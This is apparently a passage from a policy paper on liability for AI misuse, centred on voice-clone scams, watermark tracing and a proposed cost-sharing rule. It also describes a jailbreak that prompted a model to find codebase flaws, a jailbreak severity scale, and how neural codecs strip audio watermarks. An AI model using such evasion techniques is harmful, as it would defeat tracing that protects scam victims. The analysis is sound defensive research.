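The episodes show that a provider can change a live service within days or weeks. They do not show that the new controls worked. They also do not show that liability caused the change, because regulators, journalists and customers were usually pressing for the same thing. Press coverage also favours companies that respond, so if ten providers were sued and only three tightened their controls, readers would probably hear more about the three and could overestimate the effect of lawsuits.

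It will become harder to tell what prompted a provider's safety measures as claims accumulate. The Information reported that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence. OpenAI's next safety measure could be a response to that case, to a private suit or to neither. A stronger study would compare one provider's controls in places with different liability rules. X's location-based blocks would allow such a comparison for image laws.

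### Controls adopted without a settled liability rule

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside a coding model that it considered highly capable at cybersecurity. The scheme gives security professionals fewer restrictions if they verify their identity. Without it, a filter would often have to treat someone testing her employer's network the same way as an attacker probing somebody else's. OpenAI could also send suspicious requests to a less capable model. Anthropic also used query routing in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

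Anthropic had already restricted a more powerful model, which it did not plan to offer to the general public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, a limited preview of this model announced in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, it became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three of ten attempts.

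Some other controls come from company policy. Anthropic lists its misuse-detection software alongside commitments such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. According to Webull, Anthropic also treats its models as able to give significant help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, so its own policy requires stricter safeguards. The company disclosed that people had once used models without the required safeguards against biological risks. It fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. No victim could have sued over that lapse, so only the company's own checks were likely to reveal it.

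These examples suggest that providers will take some precautions before a court orders them to pay. However, unsettled liability differs from immunity, because even a small chance of a very large judgment gives a provider a reason to act. The controls also protect a provider's reputation, its government contracts and its case against stricter regulation. They mostly concern cyberattacks and weapons, which governments watch closely. The weak consent checks that Consumer Reports found at four voice services suggest that commercial pressure is less reliable against ordinary fraud.

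#### A government order

Governments can also impose controls directly. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using the Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after government researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

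Anthropic understood the trigger for the order to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, an attacker could easily have switched to one of those models, while every lawful customer of the two Anthropic models lost access. The order cut off both products quickly and completely, but it may have had little effect on total harm.

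The dispute led to a draft scale from Anthropic for rating jailbreaks. Riegler and colleagues describe the scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and reflects how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it applies, and how easily people can find and use it. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives the same result in a reasonable time without extra expertise. Unlike a simple count of successful jailbreaks, the scale therefore accounts for displacement.

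### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act may be another reason for these controls. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. But the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it calls for extensive measures against misuse. Providers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025.

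The timing is consistent with the EU AI Act having had some influence. Its duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now request information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. OpenAI's cyber scheme and Project Glasswing both appeared between those dates, when companies had to comply but could not yet be fined. But both companies had published their own policies on dangerous capabilities well before then, so the Act may have reinforced plans they already had.

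The code singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The first two match the areas where OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access. A small voice-cloning model would probably fall outside the code, and its provider's main duty under the Act would be to mark its output as artificial. Software can detect such a mark, but a person hearing the cloned voice over the telephone may not notice it.

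The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in education or the courts, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many AI agents will not count as high-risk.

### Copyright indemnities as safe harbours made by contract

In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims, provided they keep the content filters and other safeguards switched on and do not try to produce infringing material. Customers who build their own products on the models through Microsoft's cloud service must also meet further requirements, such as testing for infringing output. OpenAI's business terms offer similar protection, but not to customers who disable or ignore its filters, or who should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

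This is a conditional safe harbour made by contract instead of statute. Suppose a deployer expects copyright claims of £40,000 a year without a filter and £10,000 with it, but the filter also blocks output worth £15,000 to the deployer.

| Contract | Deployer's yearly cost with filter on | With filter off | Deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | £25,000 | £40,000 | On |
| Indemnity without conditions | £15,000 | £0 | Off |
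| Indemnity only if the filter stays on | £15,000 | £40,000 | On |

An unconditional indemnity would create moral hazard, because the deployer would save £15,000 by switching off a filter that prevents £30,000 of claims. The condition removes that incentive. The provider pays the remaining £10,000, which gives it a reason to improve the filter.

The contract gives honest customers an incentive to leave a safeguard in place, but not to notice when it has failed, unless it also denies protection to customers who should have known. It has no effect on scammers, who do not expect to be sued and have no use for an indemnity.

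A filter setting is easy to check but does not guarantee that the output is lawful. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, notes that users generally cannot tell whether an output infringes copyright, although the law usually holds infringers strictly liable. He proposes a test based on an imaginary "clean room" containing a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. If a user would copy the work in the clean room with a probability of at most β, training must ensure that the probability with the real model is at most κ. Copying should then be rare unless the user deliberately causes it.

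Cohen's test places the burden on the provider's training methods, whereas the commercial indemnities place much of it on the customer's settings. An earlier formal definition required a model's output to stay statistically close to that of a model trained without the work. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still let a user extract the work word for word, for example by recovering a little of it with each prompt. A safe harbour conditioned on such a definition would protect providers whose models still copied.

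A voice service could similarly offer to cover scam victims' claims against deployers that keep a consent check switched on. But deployers, like providers, are seldom liable for scams, so they would gain little from the offer.

### What insurers exclude and require

Some insurers have begun refusing to cover AI risks, although they could encourage better controls by charging careful companies less. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, that applies to almost any use of AI.

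An insurance exclusion leaves the company to pay the whole loss itself. If the company has the money, this can give it more reason to take care, because it can no longer pass the loss to an insurer that cannot observe its precautions. If it has too few assets, the exclusion mainly leaves victims uncompensated. Exclusions matter least for scams, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage rather than money sent to a fraudster.

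Other insurers sell cover designed for AI but require evidence first. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, assesses a model's performance before insuring against its errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links cover to an audit against its own standard, which includes adversarial tests. ElevenLabs, one of the voice services in the Consumer Reports study, obtained insurance under that standard for its conversational agents in early 2026. This insurance covers mistakes in what a customer's agent says or does, and testing for those mistakes would not show whether a stranger can clone someone's voice without permission.

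### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the US must disclose the main risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore shows in unusual detail how one model provider assesses its legal exposure. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's equivalent filing.

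Anthropic expects it could face claims for product liability, negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn, including claims over how customers use its models. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company considers it unsettled whether AI systems are products or services, which could affect how much it owes. The FTC had also sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for documents on consumer protection, privacy and product safety that month.

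Anthropic is also unsure whether platform law or its own contracts will protect it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), summarising a Reuters report on an earlier draft, says the company does not know whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms. Its contracts cap what it owes customers, but it warned that those caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for harm done by autonomous agents. Early coverage, such as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), focused on rogue agents, which are a problem of malfunction rather than misuse.

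*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warnings about "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". Anthropic added that criminals had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It also acknowledged in its draft that, despite its safeguards, people had used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence against others.

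The filing supports the earlier argument that damages may not deter the largest disasters. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover a smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement, and that the company has given some indemnities with no upper limit.

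Anthropic may also delay, restrict or cancel a model if tests reveal a problem, and it warns that doing so could harm its competitive position, according to Mercer (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*. The company had already postponed training its next major model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Its other misuse controls would not work on stolen weights, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its most valuable property.

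These statements are imperfect evidence of what the company believes. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, so its lawyers have good reason to list even remote risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone but investors. But a phishing victim who sued Anthropic could cite the filing to show that the company foresaw this kind of misuse, much as they could cite an internal test report.

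## How far the payments evidence applies to generative models

Applying the evidence about banks to model providers requires an argument by analogy, which has three steps:

1. Making banks pay for scams improved their fraud controls.
2. Model providers resemble banks in the ways that made this work.
3. Making model providers pay would therefore improve their misuse controls.

The UK evidence supports the first step fairly well, because payment firms strengthened their controls most where their liability rose most. One firm told Frontier Economics that the industry was "probably more responsive" because "we have to pay people out". The resemblance in the second step is less certain, and it varies with the type of harm and with whether the provider hosts the model, supplies it to a deployer or publishes its weights.

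### Six points of comparison

| | Payment firm | Hosted model | Deployer's product | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss a known sum? | Yes | For fraud, but seldom for other harms | As for a hosted model | As for a hosted model |
| Can investigators trace the firm's part? | Yes, by account numbers | Sometimes, through logs or hidden marks | Sometimes, but two companies hold the records | Sometimes the model, rarely the user |
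| Do losses recur often? | Thousands of times a month | Few recognised cases | Fewer for each company | Probably, but the developer seldom hears of them |
| Does the firm see the harmful act? | Yes, the payment | It sees the request and the output | The deployer sees it, the provider only part | No |
| Can it pay? | Usually | Depends on its size | Often not | Depends on the developer |
| Can wrongdoers switch? | Partly, to foreign or crypto accounts | Easily | Easily | They keep their copy |

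A bank transfer has an exact value, so nobody has to argue about how much the victim sent. The same is true of voice-clone scams, because the money still passes through a bank, but other kinds of misuse leave no such record. If someone turns a woman's photograph into a sexual image, no bank statement shows her loss, so a cost-sharing rule would need either a fixed tariff or a court to value each case.

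Recognised voice-clone scams are also much rarer than scam payments in general. In 2025 the FBI counted fraud involving AI separately for the first time. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893m out of $20.9bn for all online crime reported to the bureau. Distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5m, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. If the average loss were $10,000, that would be about 500 cases a year, whereas UK customers make about 35,000 scam payments a month. The true number of voice-clone cases is probably higher, because victims may not realise that a voice was artificial, and the FBI said that its AI figures could be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

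A company that receives few claims will find it hard to learn which controls work. Suppose a voice service receives 50 claims one year, adds a new check and receives 40 the next. Chance alone could easily produce that fall. A bank whose claims fall from 5,000 to 4,000 can be much more confident that something has changed.

A bank can also call the customer who is about to pay, who wants to avoid being robbed. A voice-cloning service can't call the intended victim, and its own customer may be the scammer, who would lie if questioned. The service would do better to ask the person whose voice the customer wants to clone, which is roughly what requiring a recorded consent statement does.

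Most UK payment firms could absorb the cost of refunds. In an illustration by Frontier Economics, even a sharp rise in refund costs lowers a firm's return on equity only from 12.5% to 11.7%. A large AI company could bear a comparable cost, but a small voice service might not survive a bad year.

Scammers can switch voice services more easily than they can avoid the banking system. Someone who steals from a UK bank account needs another account to receive the money, and the UK rule covers most domestic accounts, though some scams still seem to have moved abroad. By contrast, a scammer with a suitable computer can download a voice model and use it without opening an account anywhere.

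The analogy is therefore closest for a hosted service that sells voice cloning directly to the public. A deployer that builds a calling app on someone else's model is also like a bank, because it holds the scammer's account. A developer that publishes weights is less like a bank, because it can't close a scammer's account or refuse a request.

### Tracing an output to its source

A bank transfer identifies both banks, but nothing in an ordinary telephone call identifies the company whose software produced the voice. To hold that company liable, an investigator has to show that the voice was synthetic, that the company's service generated it, and that the scammer used it on the victim. Voicemails and voice messages leave a recording to examine, but a live call usually doesn't.

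#### Account logs

A hosted service can record which account requested each clip, when it did so, and the script and voice sample it used. These logs are the best evidence available because they can identify the customer as well as the model. If the mother in the voice-clone example had a recording, the service could search for a matching clip. If she had none, her son could supply a sample of his voice, and the service could check whether anyone had cloned it shortly before the call. A match would not prove that the scammer used the clone, but a script in which the son begs for £10,000 would make it very likely.

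However, the name on the account may be false and the card may be stolen. A provider that expects to pay for scams traced to it also has a reason to delete its records early, unless the law sets a minimum retention period. China requires services that generate synthetic media to keep logs, according to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

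Storing every customer's scripts and voice samples creates a privacy risk. A provider could instead keep a fingerprint of each clip, a short code that stays the same after small changes to the file. Different clips can share a code, so Young and colleagues recommend checking possible matches by hand and do not consider fingerprints a way to get high-confidence results.

#### Watermarks

Before anyone can search the logs, they have to know which company to ask. An audio watermark, an inaudible signal hidden in the speech, can help identify the company. *FakeMark* (2025) explains that the signal can carry a message assigned in advance to one system, and a detector later reads that message.

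Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested how well such marks survive on 1,000 speech clips, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each detector. The table gives the percentage of marked clips detected by two existing systems and by a new one that Juvela trained to resist neural codecs, which compress speech and rebuild it with a neural network.

| What happened to the clip | AudioSeal | WavMark | New system |
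|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Strong MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Opus compression, common in internet calls | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Removal of sound above 4 kHz | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| One pass through the neural codec Mimi | 1% | 0% | 84% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 2% | 0% | 22% |

The existing audio watermarks survive ordinary compression but not some neural codecs, after which the detectors flag marked audio no more often than unmarked audio. Many such codecs are free to download and preserve the quality of the voice, so a scammer could remove the watermark in a single step. The new system resists one codec much better, but not three applied in a row.

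Call conditions can further reduce detection. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a system for smartphone calls that detected 93% of watermarked speech in clean conditions, with 1% false alarms. Filtering out the lower frequencies reduced the detector's performance to little better than chance.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading its message. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) passed speech marked with AudioSeal through a neural codec at a moderate setting. AudioSeal's detector still found the mark in 98% of clips but recovered the complete message in only 20%. Without the message, an investigator may know that the speech is artificial but not who should pay. The 16-bit messages in this test allow 65,536 values, enough to number every voice company but not every customer of a large one.

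False alarms add up when an investigator tries many watermark detectors. If 20 companies each have an independent detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, a clip that none of them produced has an 18% chance of matching at least one. Watermarks can also be forged. In the attacks that *Reject and Report* (2026) considers, a forger needs only one watermarked image from a service to make other images appear to come from it. A watermark is therefore more useful for deciding whose logs to search than for proving liability.

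#### Provenance records and other marks

A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, of the file's origin and edits. Tampering breaks the signature, so a valid record is good evidence of who signed it. But a scammer can strip the record from the file, and a telephone call transmits only the sound. Young and colleagues suggest adding a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. They modelled 60 combinations of records, watermarks and fingerprints, and The Decoder reports that only 20 gave high-confidence results.

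California's AI Transparency Act, whose duties for providers are scheduled to begin in August 2026, requires hidden marks that give the provider's name, the system's version and the date. The marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that no current method makes marks that permanent. Text is even harder to mark. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, and short messages contain too little text for reliable detection, so a scam email will seldom be traceable without the provider's logs.

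#### Traces left by the model

Speech generators also leave small, unintended patterns in their output. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, trained software to recognise these patterns, and it identified the correct family of generator for 99.76% of clips from 110 families. They also set it to flag 95% of clips from generators it had never encountered, which means it would attribute the other 5% to the wrong generators. They left deliberate evasion and recordings from outside the laboratory to future work.

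*Perceptible or Not?* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why those conditions matter. Its best classifier, tested on ten generators, was right 99.7% of the time with familiar speakers, 92% with unfamiliar ones and 86% with a separate collection of recordings. Slightly reducing the precision of the audio, which most listeners did not notice, turned 48% of the classifier's correct answers into wrong ones.

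Even an accurate classifier identifies the type of model that made a clip, not the company that ran it. If five services run the same open-weight model, the classifier probably can't tell their clips apart, and only the services' logs can show which one the scammer used.

### A shared-liability rule for voice clones

Hosted voice cloning is the most promising place to extend the payments rule, because the loss is a known sum and the service can check consent and keep logs. A UK version could add the voice service to the two banks on these terms:

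| Element | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The scam qualifies for a refund under the existing rule, and a clone of a real person's voice helped to deceive the victim |
| Who pays | The hosted service where the scammer made the clip, including a deployer's product; if a deployer cannot pay, the company that hosts the model pays instead |
| Proof | An entry in the service's logs that is more likely than not to be the clip used |
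| Share | Half for the voice service and a quarter for each bank |
| Cap | £42,500 a claim, which is half the existing £85,000 limit, and 5% of the service's yearly revenue from voice products |
| Defence | The service's share falls from half to a tenth if its consent check has passed an independent test |

Bank A would still refund the mother within the usual time, and the companies would settle their shares afterwards, so she would not have to trace anything. If the claims body traced the clip, the voice service would pay £5,000 and each bank £2,500. The banks' incentives would weaken a little, but each would still lose money on every scam.

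The service would have to keep logs for longer than 13 months, the usual limit for UK claims, and search them on request. If it had no logs, a readable watermark would be sufficient proof. A company that kept no logs and did not watermark its outputs would leave neither kind of evidence, so the regulator would need the power to fine it directly.

The share of losses a service must pay matters less than how often investigators trace scams to it. Suppose scammers use one service to steal £2m a year, and a £0.4m consent check would prevent 80% of those losses. The check is clearly worthwhile, but the service pays only for the scams that are traced to it.

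| Losses traced | Service's yearly cost without the check | With the check but no defence | With the check and the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £0.30m | £0.46m | £0.41m |
| 50% | £0.50m | £0.50m | £0.42m |
| 80% | £0.80m | £0.56m | £0.43m |

With the defence, the service saves money by adopting the check once investigators can trace about 42% of losses. Without the defence, they would have to trace more than half. The defence should not remove liability altogether, because the service would then gain nothing by stopping scammers who had learned to evade the check.

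The test could resemble the one outlined earlier, in which a service had to block at least 950 of 1,000 unauthorised clones and accept at least 980 of 1,000 lawful ones. People should check the results, because automated scoring can be wrong. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge scored 40% of attacks on one chatbot as successful, but a human reviewer found no usable harmful content in those responses.

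### Four difficult claims

#### An untraceable clip

If the mother has no recording and no service finds a clone of her son's voice, the banks pay half each, as they do now. She loses nothing, but the voice service has no reason to improve. Payment firms already worry about claims whose liability remains unclear during an investigation, and adding a third payer would create more of these claims. A levy on all voice services could help fund the refunds, but a careful service would pay as much as a careless one of the same size unless the levy depended on each service's test results.

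#### A downloaded model

Resemble AI's downloadable Chatterbox voice model watermarks every clip by default, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), but anyone who runs the software can remove the code that adds the watermark. Even if the watermark remained, it would identify the model, not the scammer. The proposed rule would leave banks to bear the loss from a scam call made with the model, because making the developer pay would discourage it from publishing models without giving it any way to stop the call.

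This exemption makes downloading more attractive to scammers. If they switch, claims against hosted services will fall even though victims lose just as much. The regulator would therefore have to judge the rule by all the voice-clone losses that banks report.

Duties on other parties could narrow the gap. From January 2027, California is due to forbid sites that host models from knowingly offering any that do not add the kind of marks its law requires. Criminal law can also apply to some developers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines German law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and concludes that the person responsible for a model may be liable for supporting the user's offence, depending on factors such as content moderation. But aiding an offence requires intent, which would be hard to prove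 against a developer who was merely careless.

#### A provider abroad

The UK could require any foreign service with UK customers to pay its share as a condition of selling there. If the service refused, the regulator could ask app stores and card companies to stop dealing with it. These measures would not affect a service with no UK customers. If a scammer bought a clip from such a service and used it to defraud someone in Leeds by telephone, the banks would pay the whole refund. The call would still pass through a British telephone network, which is an argument for including telecoms companies, as Singapore and Australia have done.

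#### A false claim

A dishonest customer could clone his nephew's voice, play it during a recorded call, and send £10,000 to an accomplice. The recording, the watermark and the log entry would all be genuine, so better tracing would not expose him. Investigators would have to examine the money and the connections between the people involved. The banks are best placed to do this, and they would still have a reason to, because each would bear a quarter of the loss.

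A forged watermark is easier to handle because the service's logs would contain no matching clip. The banks might also allege cloning too readily, since each would save £2,500 on a £10,000 claim if the voice service shared the cost. A fee for unsuccessful tracing requests would discourage this, though a high fee would also deter well-founded requests.

### A rare, very large loss

Suppose an attacker uses a hosted model to help shut down an electricity network, causing losses of £2bn. No bank transfer records the sum, so businesses and insurers could argue for years about lost trade and spoiled stock. The model provider may not be able to pay half. A liability cap low enough to protect the provider would leave most of the loss with the victims and remove much of the deterrent.

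A fixed share would also be arbitrary, because the model is only one part of the attacker's system. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws planted in a test program. When they removed the hand-built components, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, though it did point to the faulty line for two. They also cite a study in which the success rate on computing tasks varied from about 20% to 80% depending on the software around the model. A court dividing the £2bn would have to decide how much of the attack to attribute to the model and how much to the rest of the system, which the attacker may have built or taken from free software.

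Even if a court could determine the share, there would be too few disasters for anyone to learn from. Ten years without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 26%. The defence for tested controls has the same weakness. Traced scams would reveal within months that a certified consent check worked badly, but the first evidence that a certified cyber safeguard worked badly might be a disaster.

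Smaller attacks, such as data theft and ransom demands against ordinary businesses, happen often enough to produce claims that provide some information. Making a provider share those losses could improve its general monitoring. But a filter that stops common attacks may not stop a skilled group that works slowly and divides its requests among several models.

Safeguards before release therefore matter more for this kind of harm, though tests before release have limits too. Riegler and colleagues explain that a developer's own tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since an outsider with better tools may get more from it. They want developers to publish their test conditions and keep monitoring the models they host. Restricting one model may also delay misuse only briefly. On 30 April 2026, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced its restricted preview, the UK's AI Security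 Institute reported that another developer's model had completed the same 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts.

### Whether voice services should share the loss

The best reason to include voice services is that some have not taken easy precautions, whereas UK banks have already added many controls. A recorded consent statement takes an honest narrator a few minutes, yet most of the services Consumer Reports tested did not ask for one. An effective check would protect customers of every bank in every country, and it would spare the mother the call itself, which a refund cannot do.

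One advantage of leaving the loss with banks and platforms is that nobody has to trace a voice to the model that generated it. A bank's controls work whichever model the scammer used, and even if the scammer used none. The same is true of a family safe word, which an expert recommends in Arshad's article.

Voice cloning is also a small part of recorded fraud. The $5m in distress scams was about 0.02% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Frontier Economics cites UK regulator figures in which 69% of fraud cases, accounting for 30% of the money lost, began on online platforms. Another 12% of cases, accounting for 31% of the money, began with calls and texts. A legislature looking for a third company to share the cost would cover far more fraud by choosing platforms or telecoms companies. A reported advertisement or telephone number is also easier to trace than a voice.

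For models that write scam messages, the case for leaving providers out of cost-sharing is very strong. The text is hard to trace, many models can produce it, and the scammer could have written it without help. The case is weaker for hosted voice cloning, because the service can refuse to clone a voice without its owner's consent. But a legislature could require that check without cost-sharing and fine services that omit it. Cost-sharing would give services a further reason to improve the check if investigators could trace enough of the losses to them. A regulator could test traceability before proposing a law by recording a few hundred clips of known origin over ordinary telephone lines and counting how many the services correctly recognise as their own.
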